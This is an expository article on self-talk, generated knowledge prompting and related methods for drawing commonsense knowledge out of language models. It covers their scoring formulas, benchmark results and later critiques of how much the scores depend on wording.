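# Self-talk, generated knowledge prompting and maieutic prompting: Yejin Choi's work on drawing knowledge out of language models

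## Commonsense questions and knowledge that a language model fails to use

Yejin Choi is a computer scientist who works on common sense in language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Between 2020 and 2022, she and her colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, published three methods that make a language model write down relevant knowledge before it answers a question: self-talk, generated knowledge prompting and maieutic prompting. All three are based on the idea that a model can have knowledge that it does not use when asked a question directly. Getting a model to show knowledge or abilities that it has but does not use is called elicitation.

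*Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020) opens with an example sentence about a concert where Alice lets Bob stand in front of her. Most readers conclude that Alice is taller than Bob, although the sentence doesn't mention height. They combine what Alice did with their own knowledge that both people want to see the stage and that a taller Bob would block Alice's view. The conclusion is only probable, because Alice may be short and letting Bob stand there out of generosity.

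In *Common Sense Reasoning*, a guest lecture for Stanford's CS25 in February 2023, Choi defined common sense as basic practical knowledge and reasoning about everyday situations and events that most people share. For example, people may leave a closet door open but should shut the fridge, because the food could spoil. Her definition leaves room for exceptions. A guest might close a friend's closet out of politeness, and an unplugged fridge in a shop can stay open because it has no food in it. She also said that language models "are not equivalent to knowledge models", however much knowledge they pick up. They are trained to produce probable text, which is often false.

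Choi writes on her homepage that a main theme of her research is the background knowledge about how the world works that is latent in large collections of data. All three methods are part of that research. Vered Shwartz was lead author of the paper on self-talk, Jiacheng Liu of the one on generated knowledge prompting, and Jaehun Jung of the one on maieutic prompting. Choi and Ronan Le Bras co-authored all three papers. Hannaneh Hajishirzi was last author of the generated knowledge paper, a position that in computer science usually goes to a senior researcher.

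### How a model picked an answer around 2020

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, classifies ways of using a model by how many examples of the task the model is given. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains an instruction or a question but no solved examples. In few-shot use, it also contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on thousands of labelled examples or more.

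GPT-3 already seemed to have knowledge that it didn't use when asked a plain question. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, it got 14.4% right zero-shot and 41.5% few-shot. A handful of solved examples can't contain the answers to all the other questions, so most of the difference must come from what the model had learned before. It is less clear how much of this was factual knowledge. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions or the style of their answers were unfamiliar to GPT-3, and some of the gain may come only from putting answers in the expected form. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the score rose only from 64.3% to 71.2%.

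Researchers measured common sense with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Two that appear in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) are CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions with five options each. One item reads "She was always helping at the senior center, it brought her what?" The right choice is "happiness", and "feel better" is one of the wrong ones. CommonsenseQA 2.0 consists of statements to judge true or false, such as the false claim that part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others. Blind guessing would score about 20% on the first benchmark and 50% on the second.

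A model that only predicts text can still take such a test. Shwartz and colleagues put each choice into a text together with the question and computed how improbable the model found the result:

$$\text{score}(a) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here *a* is the choice and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the tokens of the combined text. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1 to the sum, and one with probability 1/8 adds 3. The model's answer is the choice with the lowest average. Dividing by *n* avoids penalizing long answers for their length. On a few benchmarks, Brown and colleagues instead divided a choice's probability by its probability after "Answer:" alone, to avoid favoring common phrases.

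True/false questions work the same way, with the words "True" and "False" as the choices. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, write the standard few-shot version as

$$\hat{A} = \underset{A \in \{T,F\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p(A \mid Q, C)$$

where *Q* is the statement and *C* the solved examples in the prompt. The answer is whichever word the model finds more probable at that point.

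Neither formula checks whether anything is true. The model also writes nothing between reading the question and choosing an answer, so a relevant fact has to affect the probabilities without being written down. On CommonsenseQA, the best zero-shot scorer that Shwartz and colleagues tried got 37.2% of the development questions right, against 83.7% for the best fine-tuned system they listed and 88.9% for people. The gap between the two systems can't all be attributed to unused knowledge, because fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts and the quirks of a particular dataset.

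### Knowledge bases, and the model as a source

One remedy was to get the facts from outside the language model. ConceptNet is a knowledge graph, a collection of short statements that each link two words or phrases by a labelled relation. For example, the triple (dog, HasA, tail) stands for "a dog has a tail". Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, reported over 21 million such links between more than 8 million terms. Of these links, 18.1 million came from Wiktionary, a dictionary, so the total overstates how much common sense ConceptNet holds. Much of the everyday knowledge came from volunteers and from online games designed to collect it.

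Choi's group built *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 877,000 if-then statements that crowd workers wrote about some 24,000 everyday events. The statements cover causes, effects, intentions and feelings. For example, if X pays Y a compliment, Y will smile and may want to return it. Before X makes Y's coffee, X needs to put coffee in the filter. Other workers checked a sample of the entries and accepted 86.2% of them on average.

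No such list can cover every situation, so the group trained a model to write new entries. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned one language model on ATOMIC and another on ConceptNet. Each model was given a phrase and a relation, such as "take a nap" and *Causes*, and had to supply a second phrase, such as "have energy". Human judges accepted 77.5% of the top suggestions for ATOMIC and 91.7% for ConceptNet. When the team took ten suggestions for each ATOMIC prompt, judges accepted 56.5% of those from the full model, but 49.5% of those from a version without the initial training on ordinary text. So some of what COMET produced came from ordinary text, and training on ATOMIC entries had helped to draw it out.

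Giving a model external knowledge was also difficult, because someone had to pick the right fact. Shwartz and colleagues looked for chains of at most two ConceptNet links between a word in the question and a word in an answer, then turned each chain into a sentence and gave it to the model. This lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by an average of 3.2 points across the models they tried. A likely reason is that the benchmark's makers had chosen many wrong answers because ConceptNet linked them to the same concept as the right answer, so the search could find chains for both.

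The other possible source was the language model itself. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly. They did not fine-tune the models. The best model was the large version of BERT, which Google had trained to fill in hidden words. Its top prediction was correct for 32.3% of the facts in T-REx, a set taken from Wikidata, and for 19.2% of the commonsense facts from ConceptNet.

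A baseline that always gave the most frequent answer for each relation would have scored 22.0% on T-REx, so BERT's lead there is modest. Its lead is larger on ConceptNet, where BERT scored 19.2% and the same baseline scored 4.8%.

Petroni and colleagues also argued that their test gave only a lower bound on what a model knows, because they had used one fixed wording per relation and some other wordings worked better. A model may therefore know a fact but fail to give it in response to a particular wording. They found that BERT ranked the right answer among its top ten about 60% of the time on T-REx, but this is weaker evidence of unused knowledge than it appears. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT predicted Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct, but a model that knew only that Conti was Italian could have produced the same list.

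### Why the model was an unreliable source

People seldom write down what everyone knows. In *An A.I. Pioneer on What We Should Really Fear* (Marchese, 2022), Choi called common sense "the dark matter of intelligence" and gave the example that everyone knows a horse has two eyes, but nobody talks about it. This is called reporting bias, and *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it. In a collection of about a trillion words from the web, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. A program that extracted general facts from text extracted the fact that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the fact that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. Such text gives a model trained on it a distorted sample of the world, in which some facts may hardly appear. Sap and colleagues gave this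 bias as their reason for paying people to write ATOMIC instead of extracting it from text.

Negation causes a different problem, because one small word can make a true sentence false. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted words such as "not" into Petroni's test sentences. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On the ConceptNet sentences, the large BERT made the same first guess for both versions in 31% of pairs, and its ranking of the candidate words barely changed. The problem came from what the model had learned by predicting words. In a small artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, a BERT model trained from scratch remembered about 90% of what it had seen but got only 20% of new sentences right. After fine-tuning on true/false judgements, it got all of them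 right. BERT was tiny by later standards and these scores are dated, but in 2022 Jung and colleagues still found GPT-3 accepting both a statement and its opposite.

Even a model with all the relevant facts may have to combine several of them. To infer Alice's height, it must combine her decision to let Bob stand in front of her with the knowledge that people want to see the stage and that a tall person in front blocks the view. In 2020, Shwartz and colleagues considered it unclear whether language models could carry out several such steps using unstated knowledge. Answer scoring made this harder to find out because the model could not write intermediate steps.

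### Missing, unused and borrowed knowledge

A language model can answer a commonsense question wrongly for different reasons. It may lack the fact, in which case no rewording will help and somebody has to supply it. Or it may have the fact but fail to use it, which is the only case where elicitation in the strict sense is possible. A reasonable test for this second case is whether the model can reliably produce the fact from some prompt that does not already contain it.

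Added text can also carry knowledge from one model to another. The generator writes the added text, and the answering model chooses the answer. Shwartz and colleagues allowed the two to be the same model or different ones. Liu and colleagues mostly used GPT-3 to write the facts and other models to answer. When those facts raise the score, the answering model is using knowledge supplied by GPT-3. The gain is evidence of the knowledge GPT-3 contains, but it doesn't show what knowledge the answering model already contained.

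The golf question shows how hard it is to tell from a score alone whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it. Unicorn, a fine-tuned model, put nearly all its probability on "yes", the wrong answer. When Liu and colleagues put a sentence by GPT-3, "The player with the lowest score wins", before the question, Unicorn moved nearly all its probability to "no". This reversal would look the same whether Unicorn had never learned how golf scoring works or had learned it and failed to apply it. Only a separate test of Unicorn on the rules of golf could show which is true.

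Added text can also change an answer without supplying any knowledge. Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", for example, the model's first guess became "talk". On the ConceptNet facts in this test, the added word made BERT miss 83% of those it had previously got right. A method that writes text in front of a question can mislead the answering model in the same way. An improved score is good evidence of elicitation only if the added text is true, relevant and generated by the model that answers the question.

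## Self-talk, 2020: a model asks and answers its own questions

In self-talk, Shwartz and colleagues had a language model ask and answer questions about a problem, then added the answers to the problem before scoring the answer choices. The method needs no training or solved examples. They used it with GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by later standards.

### From a question opening to a clarification

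The generator doesn't choose freely what to ask. For each benchmark, Shwartz and colleagues wrote a list of question openings, such as "What is the purpose of", and paired each with an opening for the answer. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The generator reads the problem and a question opening, and completes the question with up to six tokens. It does this five times per opening. One result is "What is the purpose of the internship?"
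2. The generator reads the problem, the new question and the matching answer opening, "The purpose of the internship is to", and adds up to ten tokens. It writes ten answers to each question, so a single opening can produce 50.
3. The program drops malformed questions and answers. Each remaining answer is a clarification, such as "The purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs." The questions have done their work and play no further part.
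4. The answering model scores each choice together with each clarification.

The generator draws each token at random from the most probable candidates, which together hold 20% of the probability for questions and 50% for answers. The usual setting was 90%. In early trials, lower values kept the text closer to the model's training data but made it blander.

Some problems already contain a question, which the generator can answer directly. In one, Austin fought for Quinn's life, but Quinn died on the operating table. When asked why Austin did this, the generator wrote that Austin "wanted to keep him alive". The correct choice was that Austin wanted to save Quinn. This clarification already answers the question, so the answering model only has to match it to a choice.

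### How one clarification decides

The score is the same average loss as in plain scoring, usually known as cross-entropy, but with a minimum in front:

$$\text{score}(a) = \min_{c \in C}\; L(a, c)$$

Here *C* is the set of clarifications, and *L*(*a*, *c*) is the average loss for a text that combines the problem, the choice *a* and one clarification *c*. Each choice's score is its lowest loss across all the clarifications, so only the clarification that gives that loss counts. The model picks the choice with the lowest score.

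Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which Brett found an internship and Ian didn't. The task is to decide which of them found a job less quickly after graduation. The losses and the second clarification below are invented.

| Added clarification | Loss for "Brett" | Loss for "Ian" |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain scoring) | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| "The purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs." | 4.0 | 3.7 |
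| "The definition of a job is work that someone does for pay." | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Lowest loss with a clarification | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Plain scoring gives "Brett", which is wrong. Self-talk gives "Ian", because the sentence about internships lowers Ian's loss the most. But if the definition of a job had lowered Brett's loss to 3.6, the answer would have been "Brett" again, even though the definition is irrelevant to the question. Under the minimum rule, one good clarification can decide the answer even among many useless ones, but so can a misleading one. The average also includes the clarification's own tokens, so a clarification can win partly because it is easy to predict.

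### Results on six benchmarks

The table shows accuracy in percent for the best setup of each kind. In the last column, statements from COMET, the model trained on ATOMIC, replace the clarifications.

| Benchmark | Subject | Question set | Plain scoring | Self-talk | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Causes and effects of simple events | Development | 53.0 | 66.0 | 69.0 |
| MC-TACO | Duration, frequency and order of events | Test | 50.6 | 58.0 | 55.6 |
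| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | Test | 63.4 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Social IQa | Motives and reactions | Test | 41.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two words fits a gap | Test | 54.8 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | General concepts | Test | 34.0 | 26.9 | 36.2 |

Self-talk improved on plain scoring by 2.8 to 13 points on four benchmarks, made almost no difference on WinoGrande and scored 7.1 points lower on CommonsenseQA. It beat COMET on three of the six benchmarks, although COMET had learned from hundreds of thousands of statements by crowd workers. Fine-tuned models remained well ahead. On PIQA, the best one Shwartz and colleagues listed scored 77.1%, and people scored 94.9%.

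The largest gain, on COPA, is also the least reliable. The plain score of 53.0% is lower than the 55.0% from always giving the more frequent answer. Shwartz and colleagues also chose the best pairing of generator and answering model by development accuracy, and for COPA they reported accuracy on those same development questions. Self-talk had more chances of a lucky high score because eight language models for each role gave it 64 pairings to choose from, while plain scoring had only eight models.

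Averages over all the answering models avoid this problem, and they are smaller. On PIQA, clarifications from language models added between 3.6 and 4.1 points, depending on the generator, while ConceptNet added 4.1 and COMET 3.8. On COPA, the language models added 4.4 to 7.8 points, ConceptNet 6.9 and COMET 10.3. On CommonsenseQA, clarifications from every language model lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, about as much as those from ConceptNet did.

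These averages fit poorly with the idea that the clarifications helped by supplying facts. The largest GPT-2 should know more than the distilled version, a compressed model, but on PIQA the largest added 4.0 points as a generator and the distilled version added 3.6. Shwartz and colleagues also tried fragments of up to five words from a Google collection of web text, picked because they linked a word in the problem to a word in an answer choice. These fragments added 4.4 points on PIQA and 3.5 on MC-TACO, more than any other source. The size of the gain depended far more on the benchmark than on the source of the added text.

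### What people thought of the clarifications

Shwartz and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. They took up to 50 for each combination of benchmark and knowledge source, leaving out COPA because it was small. Three workers judged each one, and the majority decided. The workers found most clarifications understandable and relevant. They judged about 60% factually correct, but only about 40% helpful for solving the problem.

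Those totals include statements from COMET and ConceptNet. For the largest GPT-2, between 42% (on PIQA and Social IQa) and 62% (on CommonsenseQA) of clarifications were factually correct, and between 24% and 50% were helpful. All these numbers are rough, because pairs of workers agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a clarification was factually correct.

In one WinoGrande problem, someone prefers the zoo to the aquarium in summer because one of the two is indoors, and the model must choose which one. GPT-2 defined a zoo as an area where people can see animals in captivity. With this definition, the model switched to the right answer. The definition is true and on topic, but it doesn't indicate which place is indoors.

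The team then sorted up to 25 harmful clarifications per benchmark by type, counting a clarification as harmful if it had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Most were irrelevant, nonsensical or ungrammatical, or relevant but not enough to settle the question. For a question about how to seat a baby in a restaurant, GPT-2 wrote that the definition of "a good time" is not the same as what makes an acceptable meal. Others were false, repeated the problem or used a word in the wrong sense. For example, ConceptNet linked "brotherhood" in a passage about Islam to fraternity houses, and from there to alcohol.

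In 12.4% of the harmful cases, the clarification supported a different answer that was also reasonable. For example, one question was what people usually feel when falling in love. The benchmark's answer was "happiness", but the Google fragment "Suffering from unrequited love" supported "suffering". This happened often on CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, which may explain part of the loss on CommonsenseQA.

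### Scores that respond to wording

Shwartz and colleagues concluded that language models often solve problems correctly "for seemingly incorrect reasons". They suggested that an unhelpful clarification may still improve a score by adding related words. If so, accuracy could rise only because the clarification made the wording of the right choice more probable, without the model having brought out any knowledge.

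Three of the self-talk authors, Choi among them, went on to study how much wording matters. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right choice is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. Little is left for the rarer phrase, and a common word such as "puddle" can win. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed correcting for this by dividing out how probable a choice is anyway:

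$$\hat{a} = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\frac{p(a \mid q)}{p(a \mid d)}$$

Here *q* is the question and *d* is a short generic text, which for CommonsenseQA is "? the answer is:". The method picks the choice whose probability the question raises by the largest factor. With the largest GPT-2, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 38.5% to 47.8%, although the model had received no new text or facts. GPT-2 therefore had knowledge that plain scoring failed to show. A better formula brought it out, whereas self-talk had made the results worse.

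On COPA, Holtzman and colleagues joined the two events with "because" and "so", while Shwartz and colleagues had used "The cause for it was that" and "As a result". Without clarifications or the correction, four sizes of GPT-2 scored between 61.0% and 69.8%, compared with 66.0% for self-talk. The two experiments also differ in other ways, such as whether the score covers the whole text or only the choice, but much of self-talk's 13-point gain is probably due to a weak baseline.

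Holtzman and colleagues also reversed the COPA problems, so that the model scored the same words for both choices. In the original order, the model compares "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" with "The bar closed because it was crowded". Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log probability of that choice from about −16 to −20, although the meaning is nearly the same. In the reversed order, the model scores only "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", and the same change made almost no difference. The largest GPT-2 got 73.0% of the reversed problems right, compared with 68.4% using average scoring in the original order.

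Competing synonyms may not be the whole explanation. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) pointed out that accuracy can rise for several reasons, and calculated an upper limit on the effect of this competition. Suppose a model gives 55% of its probability to one choice, 35% to another and 10% to everything off the list. Even if all of that 10% went to synonyms of the second choice, the first would still be more probable. They found that listing the choices in the prompt moved much more probability onto them, yet accuracy sometimes fell. The correction by Holtzman and colleagues also tended to lower accuracy for models that did better with the choices in the prompt. It helped when the prompt left the choices out, as self-talk's does.

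Larger models have not made this kind of score much more dependable. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, turned each choice into a full statement and picked the one with the lowest average loss, in 95 models of up to 104 billion parameters. Accuracy rose only slowly with model size under this method, but rose steeply when the models were shown all the choices and asked to pick one. In most models, the best and second-best statements were almost tied on average, so a slight change in wording could reverse their order. Small models often did better with the loss than when asked to pick a choice, so using the loss is reasonable for GPT-2.

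Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, reworded only the correct choices in a set of school science questions and kept the wording to which a model gave the highest probability. In models with a billion parameters, accuracy rose by about 8 points. Some increase was inevitable, because the correct choices were tried in several wordings and the wrong ones in only one. When the team instead reworded only the wrong choices, accuracy fell by about 12 points. Wording alone can therefore change a score by as much as self-talk did.

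### A direct comparison with scoring by meaning

Niu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *A Semantic-based Method for Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering*, tested self-talk against a method designed to ignore wording. GPT-2 first writes 500 answers to the question without seeing the choices. A second model, a sentence encoder, turns every answer and every choice into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each choice then gets the score

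$$s(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(\frac{\cos(h_k,h_a)-1}{T}\right)$$

where *K* is 500, *h*ₖ and *h*ₐ are the vectors of the *k*-th written answer and of the choice, and *T* is 0.1. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Such an answer counts as a full vote, while one with a cosine of 0.8 counts as about 0.14 of a vote.

On the COPA test set, this method scored 79.4%, compared with 73.6% for plain scoring and 68.6% for self-talk. So self-talk made a stronger baseline worse. Across four benchmarks, self-talk beat plain scoring only on Social IQa, by 1.5 points. The self-talk system in this comparison used COMET as its generator, because that had worked best on development data, so the added knowledge came from a separate model rather than from the language model itself.

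Niu and colleagues then used a program that replaces words in the correct choice with near-synonyms until the method gets the question wrong. Accuracy on COPA fell to 4.6% for plain scoring and 8.4% for self-talk, but only to 59.0% for scoring by meaning. These figures are a worst case, since the program searches for damaging replacements, some of which may change the meaning.

A gentler test also found that adding clarifications did not remove the sensitivity to wording. Niu and colleagues translated the choices into Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back, then ranked four versions of the correct choice among 80 options. On COPA, the ranks of the four versions had a standard deviation of 13.3 places with self-talk, 9.1 with plain scoring and 4.1 with scoring by meaning. On the other three benchmarks, self-talk was about as inconsistent as plain scoring.

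Part of the success of scoring by meaning comes from the encoder, which contributes its own knowledge. When Niu and colleagues replaced it with simple averages of word vectors, accuracy on COPA dropped from 79.4% to 61.2%. Still, 5.3% of GPT-2's freely written answers strongly favored the correct choice, while 1.2% strongly favored the wrong one. This is fairly direct evidence, obtained without clarifications, that GPT-2 had some of the relevant knowledge.

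These experiments don't rule out that some clarifications helped by stating a useful fact. To separate the two effects, one can add meaningless filler and see whether accuracy still rises, as researchers did in 2026.

### Hand-written openings and a single step

Self-talk also relies on people to decide which questions to ask. Shwartz and colleagues tried generic question openings and kept those that tended to produce accurate answers. The models were good at definitions and poor at causes and timing. For Social IQa, the openings followed the categories of COMET, such as what a person wants or needs to do beforehand. The benchmark's makers had built it from ATOMIC, which uses the same categories, so the openings already pointed to the kind of knowledge the questions required, and a new kind of problem would need new ones.

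The method adds only one step of reasoning. The sentence about internships can help with the example about Brett and Ian, but a problem that depends on two unstated facts would need two clarifications that fit together. Shwartz and colleagues tried adding clarifications in pairs and got mixed results. They suggested generating each clarification in response to the previous ones, as in a conversation, and building models that can detect gaps in their own knowledge.

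## Generated knowledge prompting, 2021 to 2022, and later tests of stating facts first

Self-talk could only generate the kinds of questions for which people had written openings. For generated knowledge prompting, Liu and colleagues replaced the openings with worked examples. They gave GPT-3 a few questions, each followed by a useful fact, and it generated similar statements for a new question. Another model then chose an answer with these statements included in its input. The answering models were mostly versions of T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion parameters, and some had extra training in answering questions.

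### From five demonstrations to 20 statements

The prompt for GPT-3 consists of an instruction, five demonstrations specific to the benchmark, and the new question. For NumerSense, a benchmark of sentences with a missing number word, one demonstration pairs "penguins have ___ wings" with the knowledge "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird."

This is a good demonstration because it leaves only a short deduction to make, without stating the answer. "Penguins have two wings." would be a poor one because it answers the question, and a generator that followed it would guess answers instead of supplying facts to reason from. Liu and colleagues didn't always follow their guideline. For "there are ___ feet in a yard", their demonstration states the answer, "A yard is three feet."

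GPT-3 writes 20 statements per question, and a program drops blank and repeated ones. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, GPT-3 writes only five, but they can be twice as long.

### The most confident prediction wins

The answering model reads the plain question, then reads it again with each statement in front, one statement at a time. The method picks

$$\hat{a} = \underset{a \in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\max_{0 \le m \le M}\; p(a \mid q_m)$$

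where *A* is the set of choices, *q*₀ is the plain question, *q*ₘ is the question with the *m*-th statement in front, and *M* is the number of statements. For each version of the question, the probabilities of the choices add up to 1. The answer is the choice with the highest probability in any version.

One CommonsenseQA question asks where a heifer's master lives. Given only the question, the answering model gave "slaughter house" a probability of 0.89 and "farm house" 0.01. With the statement "The master of a heifer is a farmer." in front, "farm house" rose to 0.92. The method picks the answer with the highest probability from any prompt, with or without a statement, so the answer became "farm house". This rule makes confident mistakes hard to correct. If the model had given "slaughter house" 0.95 on the question alone, the same statement would not have changed the answer.

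As in self-talk, the answer depends on a single piece of text. But here the score leaves out the statement's own tokens, so a statement isn't favored just for being easy to predict. Liu and colleagues also tried adding or multiplying the probabilities from all the versions. On development questions from QASC, a benchmark of school science questions with eight choices each, these methods scored 56.3% and 55.9%, compared with 58.3% for taking the maximum. Accuracy rose with the number of statements up to 20 and then began to fall.

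### Results, and what other added text did

On the test questions, zero-shot T5 improved from 64.05% to 72.47% on NumerSense and from 44.89% to 55.00% on QASC. Fine-tuned models gained less, going from 76.74% to 80.33% on QASC and from 70.2% to 73.03% on CommonsenseQA 2.0.

Liu and colleagues also gave the answering models other text from GPT-3. The table shows accuracy in percent on development questions. "Continuations" are sentences GPT-3 wrote to continue the question, and "bare answers" are its attempts to answer the question.

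| Benchmark | Answering model | Plain question | Random sentences | Continuations | Bare answers | Knowledge statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense | T5, zero-shot | 67.5 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 78.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | T5, zero-shot | 39.9 | 21.8 | 42.5 | 51.8 | 47.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | T5, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 85.3 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Unicorn, fine-tuned | 69.9 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
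| QASC | T5, zero-shot | 48.2 | 49.4 | 55.8 | 52.5 | 58.3 |
| QASC | T5, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 81.5 | 84.0 |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from NumerSense, where knowledge statements added 10.5 points and random sentences added only 1, so the content of the statements mattered. On QASC with zero-shot T5, continuations generated without demonstrations produced about three quarters of the gain, so the demonstrations contributed less.

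Generated knowledge prompting is poorly suited to CommonsenseQA. With the fine-tuned model, random sentences did as well as knowledge statements, and no kind of text changed the score by more than 0.3 points. With zero-shot T5, GPT-3's answers alone worked better than its knowledge statements. Random sentences cut T5's accuracy almost to the 20% expected from guessing, which shows that irrelevant text can badly mislead a model when its most confident prediction is taken as the answer.

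Liu and colleagues also tested self-talk's question openings on CommonsenseQA, with GPT-3 as the generator and zero-shot T5 as the answering model. Accuracy was 45.37%, which was 1.89 points lower than with knowledge statements but much higher than with the question alone. Self-talk had lowered accuracy on this benchmark when older models wrote the clarifications, so much of the improvement over the original self-talk may come from GPT-3 rather than the new prompt.

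GPT-3 often failed to supply the facts that would have helped T5 most. QASC's makers built each question from two known facts, and when Liu and colleagues gave T5 those facts, it scored 76.9% zero-shot, compared with 58.3% when it was given GPT-3's statements.

### Human ratings of the statements

Two experts in language processing judged statements that GPT-3 had generated for questions from NumerSense and QASC. They rated 83% as factually correct, 72% as helpful and 13% as harmful. The sample contained only statements that the method had selected and that had changed an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so these figures don't describe GPT-3's statements in general. Liu and colleagues found that statements the method had not selected were slightly less factual and helpful.

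The experts found 93% of the statements that had corrected an answer helpful. The comparable figure for self-talk was about 40%, although crowd workers made those judgements, on other benchmarks. GPT-3's statements therefore seem to have worked more often for reasons that people could understand. Truth also mattered, since 86% of the statements that misled T5 and that the experts considered harmful were false.

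### Borrowed knowledge and GPT-3's own gain

When GPT-3 writes the facts and T5 answers, T5 uses knowledge from GPT-3. The effect of generator size fits this explanation. On NumerSense, statements from the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, raised T5's accuracy by 10.5 points. Statements from a version with 6.7 billion parameters raised it by 5.0 points, and those from versions with 1.3 billion or fewer made no significant difference. Small answering models also gained the most. With self-talk, by contrast, a larger generator had made little difference on PIQA.

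On two benchmarks, GPT-3 did better answering directly, with a few solved examples, than zero-shot T5 did with GPT-3's statements. GPT-3 scored 71.6% on CommonsenseQA and 66.1% on QASC, while T5 scored 47.3% and 58.3%. On NumerSense, T5 with the statements did better, scoring 78.0% to few-shot GPT-3's 60.5%.

Only one result bears directly on whether the method draws out knowledge a model already has. GPT-3's accuracy on NumerSense rose by 9.0 points when its own generated statements came before the questions. No other model supplied the facts, so GPT-3 must have had some knowledge that it failed to use on the plain question. This is better evidence than the self-talk experiments provide, but it comes from one benchmark about small numbers. The comparisons with random sentences and continuations used T5 and related models to answer the questions, so they don't show how much of GPT-3's gain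 came from the facts.

### Rainier: training the generator

Choi's group then trained a small model to write the statements. Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022), in *RAINIER*, started with a version of T5 with 0.77 billion parameters and taught it to imitate statements from a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward for a statement was

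$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(d_k) - \tanh(d_0)\right]$$

Here *d*₀ is the right choice's lead over the best wrong choice when the answering model is given only the question, and *d*ₖ is its lead when the model is also given the statement. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. A statement that turns a clear mistake into a clearly right answer gets a reward of nearly 1, and one that does the reverse gets nearly −1. A penalty kept the generator's statements from differing too much from the sentences it had learned to imitate.

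On five benchmarks used in training, Rainier's statements raised the answering model's average score from 55.07% to 60.36%, slightly above the 59.54% it reached with statements from the much larger GPT-3. On four new benchmarks, the average was 41.53% with Rainier's statements and 45.00% with GPT-3's, so part of Rainier's advantage was specific to the benchmarks it had trained on. Rainier's statements also helped answering models not used in its training, so it had not just learned what worked for one model.

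Rainier's reward depends on whether a statement helps answer the question, even if the statement is false. Experts judged 64% of the statements that decided an answer to be correct and 25% to be false. Rainier also provides little evidence about elicitation, because its generator had learned from GPT-3's statements and from rewards based on the correct answers.

### Recalled facts against filler

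Later models often write down facts without a special prompt, because developers train them to produce a reasoning trace before the final answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why a reasoning trace helps with simple factual questions, which seem to need no reasoning. They don't cite any of Choi's three methods, but they compare a model's own facts with meaningless text of similar length, which is close to the control missing for GPT-3's gain.

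They used three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, and two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. They sampled 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, all three models were more likely to give the right answer at least once, and for Qwen3-32B this likelihood nearly doubled on SimpleQA-Verified. Questions labelled as complex did not appear to benefit more than simple ones, although there were few complex questions.

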